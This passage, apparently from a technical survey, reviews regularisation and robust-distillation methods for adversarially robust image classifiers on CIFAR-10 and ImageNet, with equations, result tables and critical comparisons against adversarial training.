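The margin must be large, its gradient small and the loss surface close to linear. Finlay and Oberman argue that their slope estimate also controls the linearity error, since the curvature between $x$ and $x+hd$ affects the estimate. This control extends only a very short distance, because at their setting of $h=0.01$, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale, the step changes each CIFAR-10 value by about 0.00018, or 1/170 of the usual perturbation budget.

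With $\lambda=1$, their CIFAR-10 network had 91.0% clean accuracy and 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest of four attacks, PGD and three others known to work against gradient masking. PGD-AT had 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% under attack. Training with the penalty took 5.2 hours, compared with 12.1 for PGD-AT and 2.1 for ordinary training. The text describes the difference in robustness as about five points, but the table shows almost 13 at 8/255. At 2/255, a PGD-AT network trained for that budget was less than two points more accurate under attack. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 29.6%, so a weak penalty could explain at least part of the 0% in the TRADES comparison.

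Finlay and Oberman also used their inequality to estimate robustness without an attack. The estimate isn't a guarantee, because $\omega$ has to be estimated from samples. For the $\lambda=1$ network at 8/255, the estimated upper bound on the error was 55.3%, but the attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

On ImageNet, training with this method took 34 hours on four GPUs, only about two thirds longer than normal training. Robustness was modest, as even the top-5 error was 52.8% at 2/255 and 95.9% at 8/255. These networks used the Euclidean penalty, which is not the natural one for l-infinity attacks.

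### Smooth activations and the ImageNet result

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training. Their loss uses the first-order term from the Taylor expansion directly, without squaring it:

$$0.8\,\mathrm{CE}+1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}\|_1$$

with $\epsilon=4/255$. Dividing by $\sigma=0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Relative to cross-entropy, the penalty has 1.5 times the weight that the expansion gives it.

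They started from a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image network, and trained it with the penalty for 100 epochs. The model reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for three-step adversarial training with a leading recipe, and its clean accuracy was half a point higher. Each batch took 1.85 seconds, versus 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the cross-entropy weight to 0.6 increased AutoAttack accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

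The gap to adversarial training grew with the budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as one would expect if the first-order estimate gets worse at larger budgets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained at that budget.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the much worse results of earlier attempts to the activation function. Older networks mostly use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so the logits consist of linear pieces that meet at kinks. A small weight update can move an image across a kink and abruptly change its input gradient, and the derivative of the penalty does not account for this change. GeLU and SiLU are similar functions without the kink.

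To test this, they replaced the activations in a ResNet-50 and trained every version with the same recipe. With ReLU, the gradient penalty gave 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack and 16.94% clean accuracy. With GeLU, it gave 30.00% under AutoAttack and 60.34% clean. For adversarial training, switching from ReLU to GeLU raised AutoAttack accuracy by only one point. This is good evidence that smoothness matters for exact gradient penalties, but not all gradient penalties fail with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman used ReLU and reached 41% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their slope estimate compares the loss at two points and so reflects some of the kinks between them.

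Gradient norms change drastically early in training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that a non-adaptive optimiser or a high initial learning rate could make accuracy collapse even in smooth networks.

They also tried changing the direction of the gradient instead of its size. Robust networks tend to have gradients concentrated on the edges in an image. A loss that aligned the gradients of the class scores with those edges, with no penalty on their size, gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for an undefended network.

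### Jacobian regularisation

A Jacobian penalty acts on the logits, so making the network more confident doesn't hide their sensitivity. The usual measure is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries:

$$\|J\|_F^2=\sum_k\|\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2$$

This gives every class and every pixel direction equal weight, whereas the KL term weights classes by their probabilities and TRADES searches for the worst direction. However, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is at most 1/2, so for small perturbations the KL divergence is at most $\tfrac14\|J\|_F^2\|\delta\|_2^2$.

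Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training had finished. They used the square root of the summed squares, with a weight of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. To first order, they show that the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction has a Euclidean length of at least

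$$\frac{\min_{k\ne y}(z_y-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

As with logit squeezing, the penalty helps only if the gaps between logits shrink by a smaller factor than the Jacobian does.

The main robustness measure was the average length of the perturbations found by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised this average from 1.21% of the image's length to 3.42%, and clean accuracy slightly from 88.79% to 89.16%. Adversarial training alone reached 1.23%, barely better than no defence, which suggests a weak baseline. Combining the two methods gave 6.03%. The other tests used FGSM and an attack that changes a few pixels at a time. None of these three attacks is a substitute for many-step PGD, and DeepFool relies on the same linear approximation as the penalty.

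Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, so ImageNet would need 1,000. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoid this with random projections. For a random direction $v$ of length one in the space of the $K$ logits,

$$\|J\|_F^2=K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$$

A single random $v$ per image gives an unbiased estimate with one extra differentiation, and the errors partly cancel across a batch. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used this estimate to improve ordinary accuracy, and found no drop in accuracy compared with the exact penalty. In tests by Hoffman and colleagues, one projection per image in batches of 100 gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation. Training took 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

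With a weight of 0.01, the penalty cut the average Jacobian norm on MNIST from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The penalised network also beat an adversarially trained one under PGD with a budget of 32/255. But the adversarial training used FGSM steps of at most 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, less than a twelfth of the attack's budget, so the result shows that the penalty beats a weak form of adversarial training, not that it beats PGD-AT.

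### Curvature regularisation

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) began by examining how adversarial training changes the loss surface. They took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on adversarial examples. This made the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature in different directions, much smaller.

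A less curved surface also makes single-step attacks nearly as effective as multi-step ones. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

They then derived bounds on the shortest successful perturbation $r^*$, measured by Euclidean length and assuming that the second-order expansion is exact. Let $c$ be how much the loss can rise before the prediction changes, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Then

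$$\|r^*\|\ge\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right)$$

With $\|g\|_2=1$ and $c=1$, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature $\nu$ goes to zero, and falls to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.33 at $\nu=12$. Two images with the same loss and gradient can therefore differ greatly in robustness, even though a gradient penalty would be the same for both.

Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient a short distance away:

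$$\frac1{h^2}\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Averaging this over random directions $z$ measures the curvature in all directions. CURE instead concentrates on directions where high curvature is likely, which saves computation because each direction needs another backward pass. The gradient helps identify these directions. Its cosine similarity with the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

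The step $h$ must not be too small, because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. Their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when the surface bends sharply over a longer distance.

The table compares derivative penalties with adversarial training in the same study. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy.

| Penalty and network | Data and budget | Test attack | With penalty | Adversarial training |
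|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared l1 gradient, ResNeXt-34 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best of four attacks | 91.0% / 41.3% | 83.7% / 54.0% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| CURE, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| l1 gradient, ResNet-50 with ReLU | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
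| l1 gradient, ResNet-50 with GeLU | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| l1 gradient, Swin Transformer | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 77.8% / 51.6% | 77.2% / 56.1% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as comparable to adversarial training, which is generous because it trails by 7.4 and 4.4 points. Their results do support the narrower claim that low curvature is one cause of robustness, since the networks' accuracy under attack rose from 0% to between 36% and 41% without training on adversarial examples.

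### Local linearity

CURE measures curvature at a chosen distance and in chosen directions. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead search the whole budget for the point where the linear estimate is worst:

$$\gamma(\epsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-g^\top\delta\big|$$

In the two-class example above, this error is 0.003 at 1/255 and 1.23 at 8/255 along the direction shown. By definition, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than $|g^\top\delta|+\gamma$. The training loss therefore adds two weighted penalties to the clean cross-entropy, one on $\gamma$ and one on $|g^\top\delta|$ at the perturbation where the linear estimate is least accurate.

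Unlike a pure gradient penalty, local linearity regularisation needs an inner search similar to an attack. But it directly penalises the jagged loss surfaces that cause gradient masking, so a short search is less likely to mislead training. Qin and colleagues reported that it trained significantly faster than adversarial training and reached 47% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under a strong untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it matched the best results of the time.

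### TASER

A recent method asks which directions the penalty should cover. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use the score of the training data, $\nabla\ln p(x)$, where $p$ is now the probability density of images. It points in the direction in which an image most quickly becomes more typical. They combine it with derivatives of a scalar function $f$ of the network's output:

$$r(x)=\Delta f(x)+\nabla\ln p(x)^\top\nabla f(x)$$

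$\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each pixel. The penalty is the variance of $r$ over a batch. In the adversarial experiments, $f$ is the smooth logit margin that MMA also uses, and a pretrained image diffusion model supplies the score. If the data were standard Gaussian, the penalty would equal the sum of a squared gradient penalty and a squared curvature penalty. For real images, the penalty weights directions unequally.

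TASER is mainly intended to improve accuracy on naturally corrupted data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the extra information raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.39% with a plain Jacobian penalty to 81.78% with TASER. Ordinary training reached 73.36%.

Kozyra and Reinert also added TASER to several adversarial losses when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the usual random crops and flips. AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 rose from 18.9% to 27.7% for TRADES and from 18.4% to 28.3% for MART, while training took about a fifth to a quarter longer. TASER on its own, with no adversarial examples in training, reached 10.6%.

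These gains disappeared under a normal training recipe. In a separate set of TRADES runs, the effect on AutoAttack accuracy depended on the image alterations used in training.

| Image alterations | TRADES | TRADES with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 34.4% | 25.7% |

With flips and crops, TASER also lowered clean accuracy by 12.2 points. The 34.4% baseline is itself low, since Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 48.10% for TRADES with the same type of network. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the score model gives poor directions for altered images, but they did not adapt it to those images in this experiment.

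## Distillation from a robust teacher

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger, already trained network, the teacher. These probabilities show which wrong classes an image resembles, so a student can often learn more from them than from the labels alone. Defensive distillation was an early attempt to gain robustness by distilling an ordinary network into another of the same architecture. It only masked gradients, and stronger attacks broke it.

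Later methods start from a teacher that is already robust. They are mainly meant for networks small enough to run on phones, because adversarial training works better on large networks. With a suitable teacher, the best of them beat TRADES by at least two points under AutoAttack. But some of the most robust teachers produce students that are less robust than networks trained with TRADES.

### Adversarially robust distillation

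Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first tried distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no attack during training. A PGD-AT ResNet-18 teacher had 44.46% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and its MobileNetV2 student had 38.21%. A PGD-AT WRN-34-10 teacher had 45.75%, but its student had only 5.46%, despite a clean accuracy of 92.49%, eight points higher than the teacher's. Perhaps the larger teacher had nearly memorised the training images, so its outputs on them were close to hard labels and the student trained much like an ordinary network.

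Their method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), adds an attack on the student. With $S$ for the student and $T$ for the teacher, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^t(x),y\big)+\alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^t(x)\,\|\,S^t(x+\delta)\big)$$

and the attack chooses $\delta$ to maximise the student's cross-entropy with the label. (Papers differ in the order of the two outputs in the KL divergence. The target comes first here.) The superscript $t$ is the softmax temperature, and the factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set $\alpha=1$, which removes the clean loss.

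The KL term is the TRADES penalty, except that the target for the perturbed image is the teacher's output on the clean image instead of the student's own. The teacher is frozen, so the student cannot lower the penalty by becoming less confident on the clean image, as it can in TRADES.

On CIFAR-10, the temperature was 30, which makes the softened probabilities nearly equal. The quadratic expansion of the KL divergence then gives

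$$t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac1{2K}\sum_k(u_k-\bar u)^2$$

where $u$ is the teacher's clean logits minus the student's perturbed logits and $\bar u$ is the mean of $u$ over the $K$ classes. At this temperature, ARD is close to adversarial logit pairing with the teacher's logits as the target, except that shifts common to all logits have no effect.

A MobileNetV2 student distilled from a TRADES-trained WRN-34-10, with about 5% as many parameters as the teacher, reached 82.63% clean accuracy and 50.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same student network reached 80.50% clean and 46.90% PGD accuracy when trained with PGD-AT, and 83.59% clean and 44.79% PGD accuracy with TRADES. Distillation took no longer than PGD-AT because the teacher's outputs on clean inputs never change and can be stored in advance.

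ARD also helped when teacher and student had the same architecture. Distilling the PGD-AT ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 raised accuracy under PGD from 44.46% to 51.21%, so the teacher doesn't need to be larger or more robust than the student. However, the teacher's clean accuracy was only 76.54%, which is low for this network, and Goldblum and colleagues did not use AutoAttack.

### RSLAD

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, argued that the outputs of a robust network, which they call robust soft labels, are better targets than hard labels throughout training. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), therefore removes the label from both terms and from the attack:

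$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attack maximises the KL divergence in the second term. There is no temperature.

| Loss | Target for the clean output | Target for the perturbed output | Training attack maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Label | Student's own clean output | KL from the student's clean output |
| ARD | Label, usually with zero weight | Teacher's clean output | Cross-entropy with the label |
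| RSLAD | Teacher's clean output | Teacher's clean output | KL from the teacher's clean output |

In the running example, the student outputs (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the perturbed copy. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image. The divergence for the perturbed copy is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.1}=0.097$$

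and the same calculation for the clean image gives 0.033. At $\alpha=5/6$, the best value in Zi and colleagues' search, the RSLAD loss is $0.033/6+5\times0.097/6=0.086$.

Before weighting, the gradient with respect to the logits on the perturbed image is the student's output minus the teacher's, (−0.2, 0.2, 0). Cross-entropy with the label would give (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). RSLAD stops raising the true class's probability at the teacher's value of 0.7, whereas cross-entropy would keep widening the margin. On the clean image, the student is already more confident than the teacher, so RSLAD lowers the student's probability for the true class.

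The table shows results for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The teacher is the published TRADES WRN-34-10, with 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% under AutoAttack. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under PGD. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs, longer than usual, so the first three rows come from their 300-epoch runs of the other losses.

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
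|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 82.06% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% | 48.72% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| RSLAD with smoothed labels, no teacher | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| RSLAD with an ordinary, non-robust teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |

At its best checkpoint, ARD was barely more robust than TRADES, though its clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher. RSLAD beat TRADES by two points in robustness and 1.3 in clean accuracy, and lost almost nothing by the end of training. RSLAD's attack and training loss worked best together. Switching ARD to the RSLAD attack raised AutoAttack accuracy from 49.70% to 50.35%, switching only the training loss raised it to 49.94%, and switching both raised it to 51.49%.

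On CIFAR-100, the teacher was a WRN-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy and 30.03% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 student reached 57.74% clean and 26.70% AutoAttack accuracy with RSLAD, 60.64% and 25.65% with ARD, and 55.23% and 23.94% with TRADES.

### Whether any soft labels would do

The last two rows of the table test whether the gain comes from the teacher's robustness or only from softer targets. Smoothed labels beat PGD-AT by about three points at both checkpoints, so Zi and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust soft labels do not help holds only for the ordinary teacher. Soft targets alone may account for nearly half of RSLAD's lead over PGD-AT at the best checkpoint and less than a third at the last.

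The ordinary teacher is also a poor test of whether soft labels help, because its outputs are close to hard labels. Either its lack of robustness or its confidence could explain the low score. In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary teachers with ARD at a temperature of 30, and their MobileNetV2 students reached 42.51% and 44.61% accuracy under PGD, lower than with PGD-AT. But ARD applies this temperature to both networks, so a student that matches the softened outputs perfectly is as confident as its teacher.

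Label smoothing softens the labels of all images by the same amount, while a robust teacher's predictions are more confident for some images than for others. Later experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

### Correcting the teacher's targets

Three methods respond to ways in which the teacher's clean output can be a bad target.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, noticed that the teacher's accuracy on the student's adversarial images falls during training. The teacher learned to resist perturbations made on itself, and the student's perturbations become harder as the student improves. Their introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) therefore gives the student's own clean output a larger role where the teacher fails. The version based on ARD minimises

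$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)+\big(1-T_y(x+\delta)^{\beta}\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $T_y$ is the teacher's probability for the true class. The added term is the TRADES penalty with a weight for each image. At their setting of $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.07 if the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.5, and 0.37 if it gives only 0.01. The teacher therefore dominates even on images where it is badly wrong. The added term stays off for the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, because the student's own outputs are not yet reliable.

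The gains were small. With a TRADES ResNet-18 as the teacher (81.26% clean accuracy and 49.47% under AutoAttack), a ResNet-18 student reached 81.50% and 49.92% with ARD, and 80.63% and 50.17% with IAD. In Zi and colleagues' 300-epoch runs with the larger teacher, IAD scored 49.54% under AutoAttack, slightly less than ARD.

A different remedy is to keep the true label in the target. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, proposed adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD), which minimises

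$$\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x+\delta),\ \alpha\,T(x+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,y\big)$$

Mixing the true label into the target can correct the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher outputs (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on a perturbed image of the first class, averaging this with the label gives (0.65, 0.3, 0.05), which ranks the right class first but still shows that the image is likely to be confused with the second. With a robust teacher, robustness was highest when the label had only a small share of the target.

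Maroto and colleagues used students and teachers of the same architecture to test whether distillation can improve a network even when it is not compressing a larger one.

| Student | Teacher | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None (PGD-AT) | 84.22% | 46.99% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 86.28% | 44.63% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 82.70% | 47.66% |
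| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Four PGD-AT networks, averaged | 82.96% | 47.96% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None (PGD-AT) | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 62.09% | 19.56% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 56.87% | 24.61% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10, stronger recipe | None | 87.78% | 58.18% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10, stronger recipe | Same recipe | 88.40% | 61.23% |

Maroto and colleagues found that an ordinary teacher raised the student's clean accuracy, by more than five points on CIFAR-100 with almost no loss of robustness. A robust teacher raised the student's robustness, though on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 the gain was under one point and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Stopping the teacher's training early also made the student more robust. They suggest that a teacher memorises images late in training, and its predictions become too confident to reflect how classes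 resemble each other.

AdaAD, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2023, also queries the teacher on the perturbed image, but in the attack as well as in the loss. In the notation of Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

ARD and RSLAD train the student to match the teacher's clean output everywhere in the neighbourhood, even where the teacher's own output changes. AdaAD searches for the point where the two networks disagree most and trains the student to match the teacher there. Its objective is the self-consistent robust error of Pang and colleagues, with the teacher's output in place of the true distribution of labels. Each attack step needs a backward pass through the teacher. Lee and Chung made the attack almost four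 times faster by replacing the teacher with a linear approximation.

In earlier tests, Goldblum and colleagues found that using the teacher's output on the perturbed image lowered both clean and robust accuracy. When Zi and colleagues used this output in both the RSLAD attack and the adversarial term, they got 79.04% clean accuracy and 49.83% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.95% and 51.26% when they used it only in the adversarial term. But in Lee and Chung's comparison, AdaAD students were more robust than RSLAD students with all fifteen teachers, by 0.1 to 3.6 points. It isn't clear why the results disagree, but the teachers were different, and the attacks may have handled the teacher's gradients differently.

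### Why a stronger teacher can make a weaker student

Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to distill six teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. Student accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.75% with a ResNet-18 teacher, rose to 51.49% with a WRN-34-10, and fell to 50.27% with a WRN-70-16, which was the most robust teacher at 57.20%. They call this robust saturation and attribute it to teachers that are too complex for the student to imitate. The evidence is thin, because the differences are about one percentage point and another group trained the two largest teachers with its own recipe.

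Lee and Chung (2025) tested the explanation on a larger scale, with fifteen RobustBench teachers and six distillation methods. The table shows some of the teachers. The Cui network is the one trained with decoupled KL divergence. For comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%.

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy, mean of six methods |
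|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% |
| Cui, WRN-28-10 | 67.73% | 48.10% |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 42.05% |
| Carmon, WRN-28-10 | 59.53% | 48.50% |
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% |

Teacher size cannot be the main cause, because three of these teachers have the same architecture and their students still differ by more than six points. The large Rebuffi network is also one of the best teachers.

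The poor teachers were also still highly confident in the true class on adversarial images generated against the student, while the good teachers were usually right but less confident. Students of confident teachers showed more robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new images late in training.

Lee and Chung relate this to how often the student's perturbations transfer to the teacher. They count an image as transferable if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under an attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the clean image. The share of transferable images was 98% for the Chen teacher and 15% for the Gowal teacher. The share also depends on the student, since it rose from 20% to 33% when they changed the training loss and kept the same teacher. It may therefore be partly a result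 of good distillation rather than a cause.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about confidence. They mixed the outputs of the Rebuffi teacher, one of the good teachers, with increasing amounts of the true label, which makes the targets sharper and more accurate without changing the teacher. The students' predictions varied more between different halves of the training data, and robust overfitting tended to be worse where this variation was larger. An accurate and very confident teacher therefore provides little more than the hard label.

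Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on its perturbed copy. It builds on AdaAD and on IGDM, a loss term that matches how the student's and teacher's outputs change with the perturbation. With the Bartoldson teacher, SAAD raised the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.94% to 50.34% and lowered its clean accuracy from 84.75% to 84.27%. SAAD also averages the student's weights over the second half of training, which may account for some of the gain. Switching to a WRN-34-20 teacher, which itself scores only 57.71% under AutoAttack, improved robustness more. With that teacher, plain AdaAD gave 85.10% clean accuracy and 52.43% AutoAttack accuracy, and SAAD added only 0.3 points to the latter.

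Confident teachers are less of a problem on harder datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, one such teacher had 65.19% clean accuracy and 31.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its RSLAD student reached 53.18% and 21.42%. The same small network trained with TRADES reached 42.06% and 13.33%.

### Images the student cannot learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes the harm done by confident teachers to a particular set of training images. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each architecture with PGD-AT, TRADES and ARD, and picked out the images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their most robust epoch. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, there were 8,979 such images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn more of the images robustly, so a large teacher may be confident about images that a small student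 cannot learn robustly.

The gradient with respect to the perturbed logits shows why this could do damage. Suppose a two-class student cannot find any robust feature in an image and outputs (0.5, 0.5). If the teacher also outputs (0.5, 0.5), the gradient is zero. If the teacher outputs (0.99, 0.01), the gradient for the true class's logit is −0.49, and it stays large until the student fits the image in some other way, such as by memorising noise in it.

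Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network. The data contain two robust features, and the student can represent only one, which it learns under either teacher. With a teacher that is unsure about images containing the other feature, the student's robust error on new images with the learnable feature goes to zero. With a confident teacher, the student memorises noise and its robust error on those new images stays near one half or higher. The model is very stylised, because the student cannot represent the second feature by construction and the training attack may change only the part of the image that contains the signal.

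Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. As Lee and Chung replaced more of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, up to 20%, robust overfitting got worse for PGD-AT and for students of the Gowal WRN-28-10, but not for students of the Chen WRN-34-10. They also shuffled the labels of all the unlearnable images before PGD-AT. Robust test accuracy was almost the same throughout training as with the correct labels, so the network apparently learned nothing useful from those images. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did serious harm. These results fit the earlier finding by Lee, Lee and colleagues that removing the hardest images can help adversarial training.

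The table compares two teachers across five methods. Each cell gives the ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy and then its AutoAttack accuracy, both at the end of training. The confident teacher, a Gowal WRN-70-16, has 88.74% clean accuracy, 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The unsure teacher, a Chen WRN-34-20, has 86.03% clean accuracy, 57.71% under AutoAttack, and an average entropy of 1.882 on those images. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.303.

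| Method | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.26% / 40.07% | 85.26% / 49.62% |
| IAD | 84.41% / 40.49% | 84.83% / 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 84.37% / 38.40% | 84.44% / 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 84.10% / 40.51% | 85.69% / 52.08% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 84.50% / 43.91% | 85.26% / 52.73% |

Changing the teacher moved AutoAttack accuracy by 8 to 12 points, while the methods differed by at most 5.5 points with either teacher. Robust overfitting explains only part of the gap between teachers. Under 20-step PGD, the two teachers' students averaged 42.46% and 54.97% at the end of training, a difference of 12.5 points. At their peaks they averaged about 49.7% and 55.5%, so stopping early would have closed roughly half of that gap.

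These findings give a practical way to choose a teacher before distilling. Lee and Chung train one PGD-AT network with the student's architecture, collect the training images it misclassifies under attack at its most robust epoch, and measure each candidate teacher's average entropy on them. Across 19 RobustBench teachers, student robustness correlated positively with this entropy and negatively with the teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy. High entropy alone cannot be enough, since a teacher that outputs equal probabilities for every image would have the highest score and teach the student nothing. All 19 teachers were already more robust than the student could become through PGD-AT or TRADES.

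## How the losses compare under the same recipe and the same attack

Papers on these losses use different networks, training schedules and attacks, so ranking the losses by reported accuracy means little. When researchers train networks with the same recipe and test them with AutoAttack, most of the losses score within about three points of PGD-AT, but MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL score well below it. Ordinary training settings and extra data often matter more than the choice of loss.

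### Reported accuracy against AutoAttack

The table sets the robust accuracy that four papers reported on CIFAR-10 beside a later AutoAttack result.

| Loss | Reported accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Network behind the AutoAttack figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.61% | 53.08% | The published one |
| MART, with extra data | 65.04% | 56.29% | The released one, possibly not the one in the paper |
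| MMA | 47.18% | 43.1% | Retrained by Kanai and colleagues |
| GAIRAT | 57.81% | 41.8% | Retrained by Kanai and colleagues |

GAIRAT's reported accuracy is slightly higher than that of TRADES, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 11 points lower. The last two rows are less direct evidence than the first two, because different training may explain part of the drop. The retrained MMA networks had 87.8% clean accuracy, compared with 84.36% in the original paper, so they had probably given up some robustness. But PGD-AT reached 51.9% under AutoAttack with the same architecture in the same study, well above both.

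### Early stopping

Part of TRADES's original lead over PGD-AT came from stopping training early. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped one epoch later, while Mądry and colleagues trained PGD-AT for 200 epochs. Robust overfitting usually sets in after the learning rate drops, so the PGD-AT network had far longer to lose robustness.

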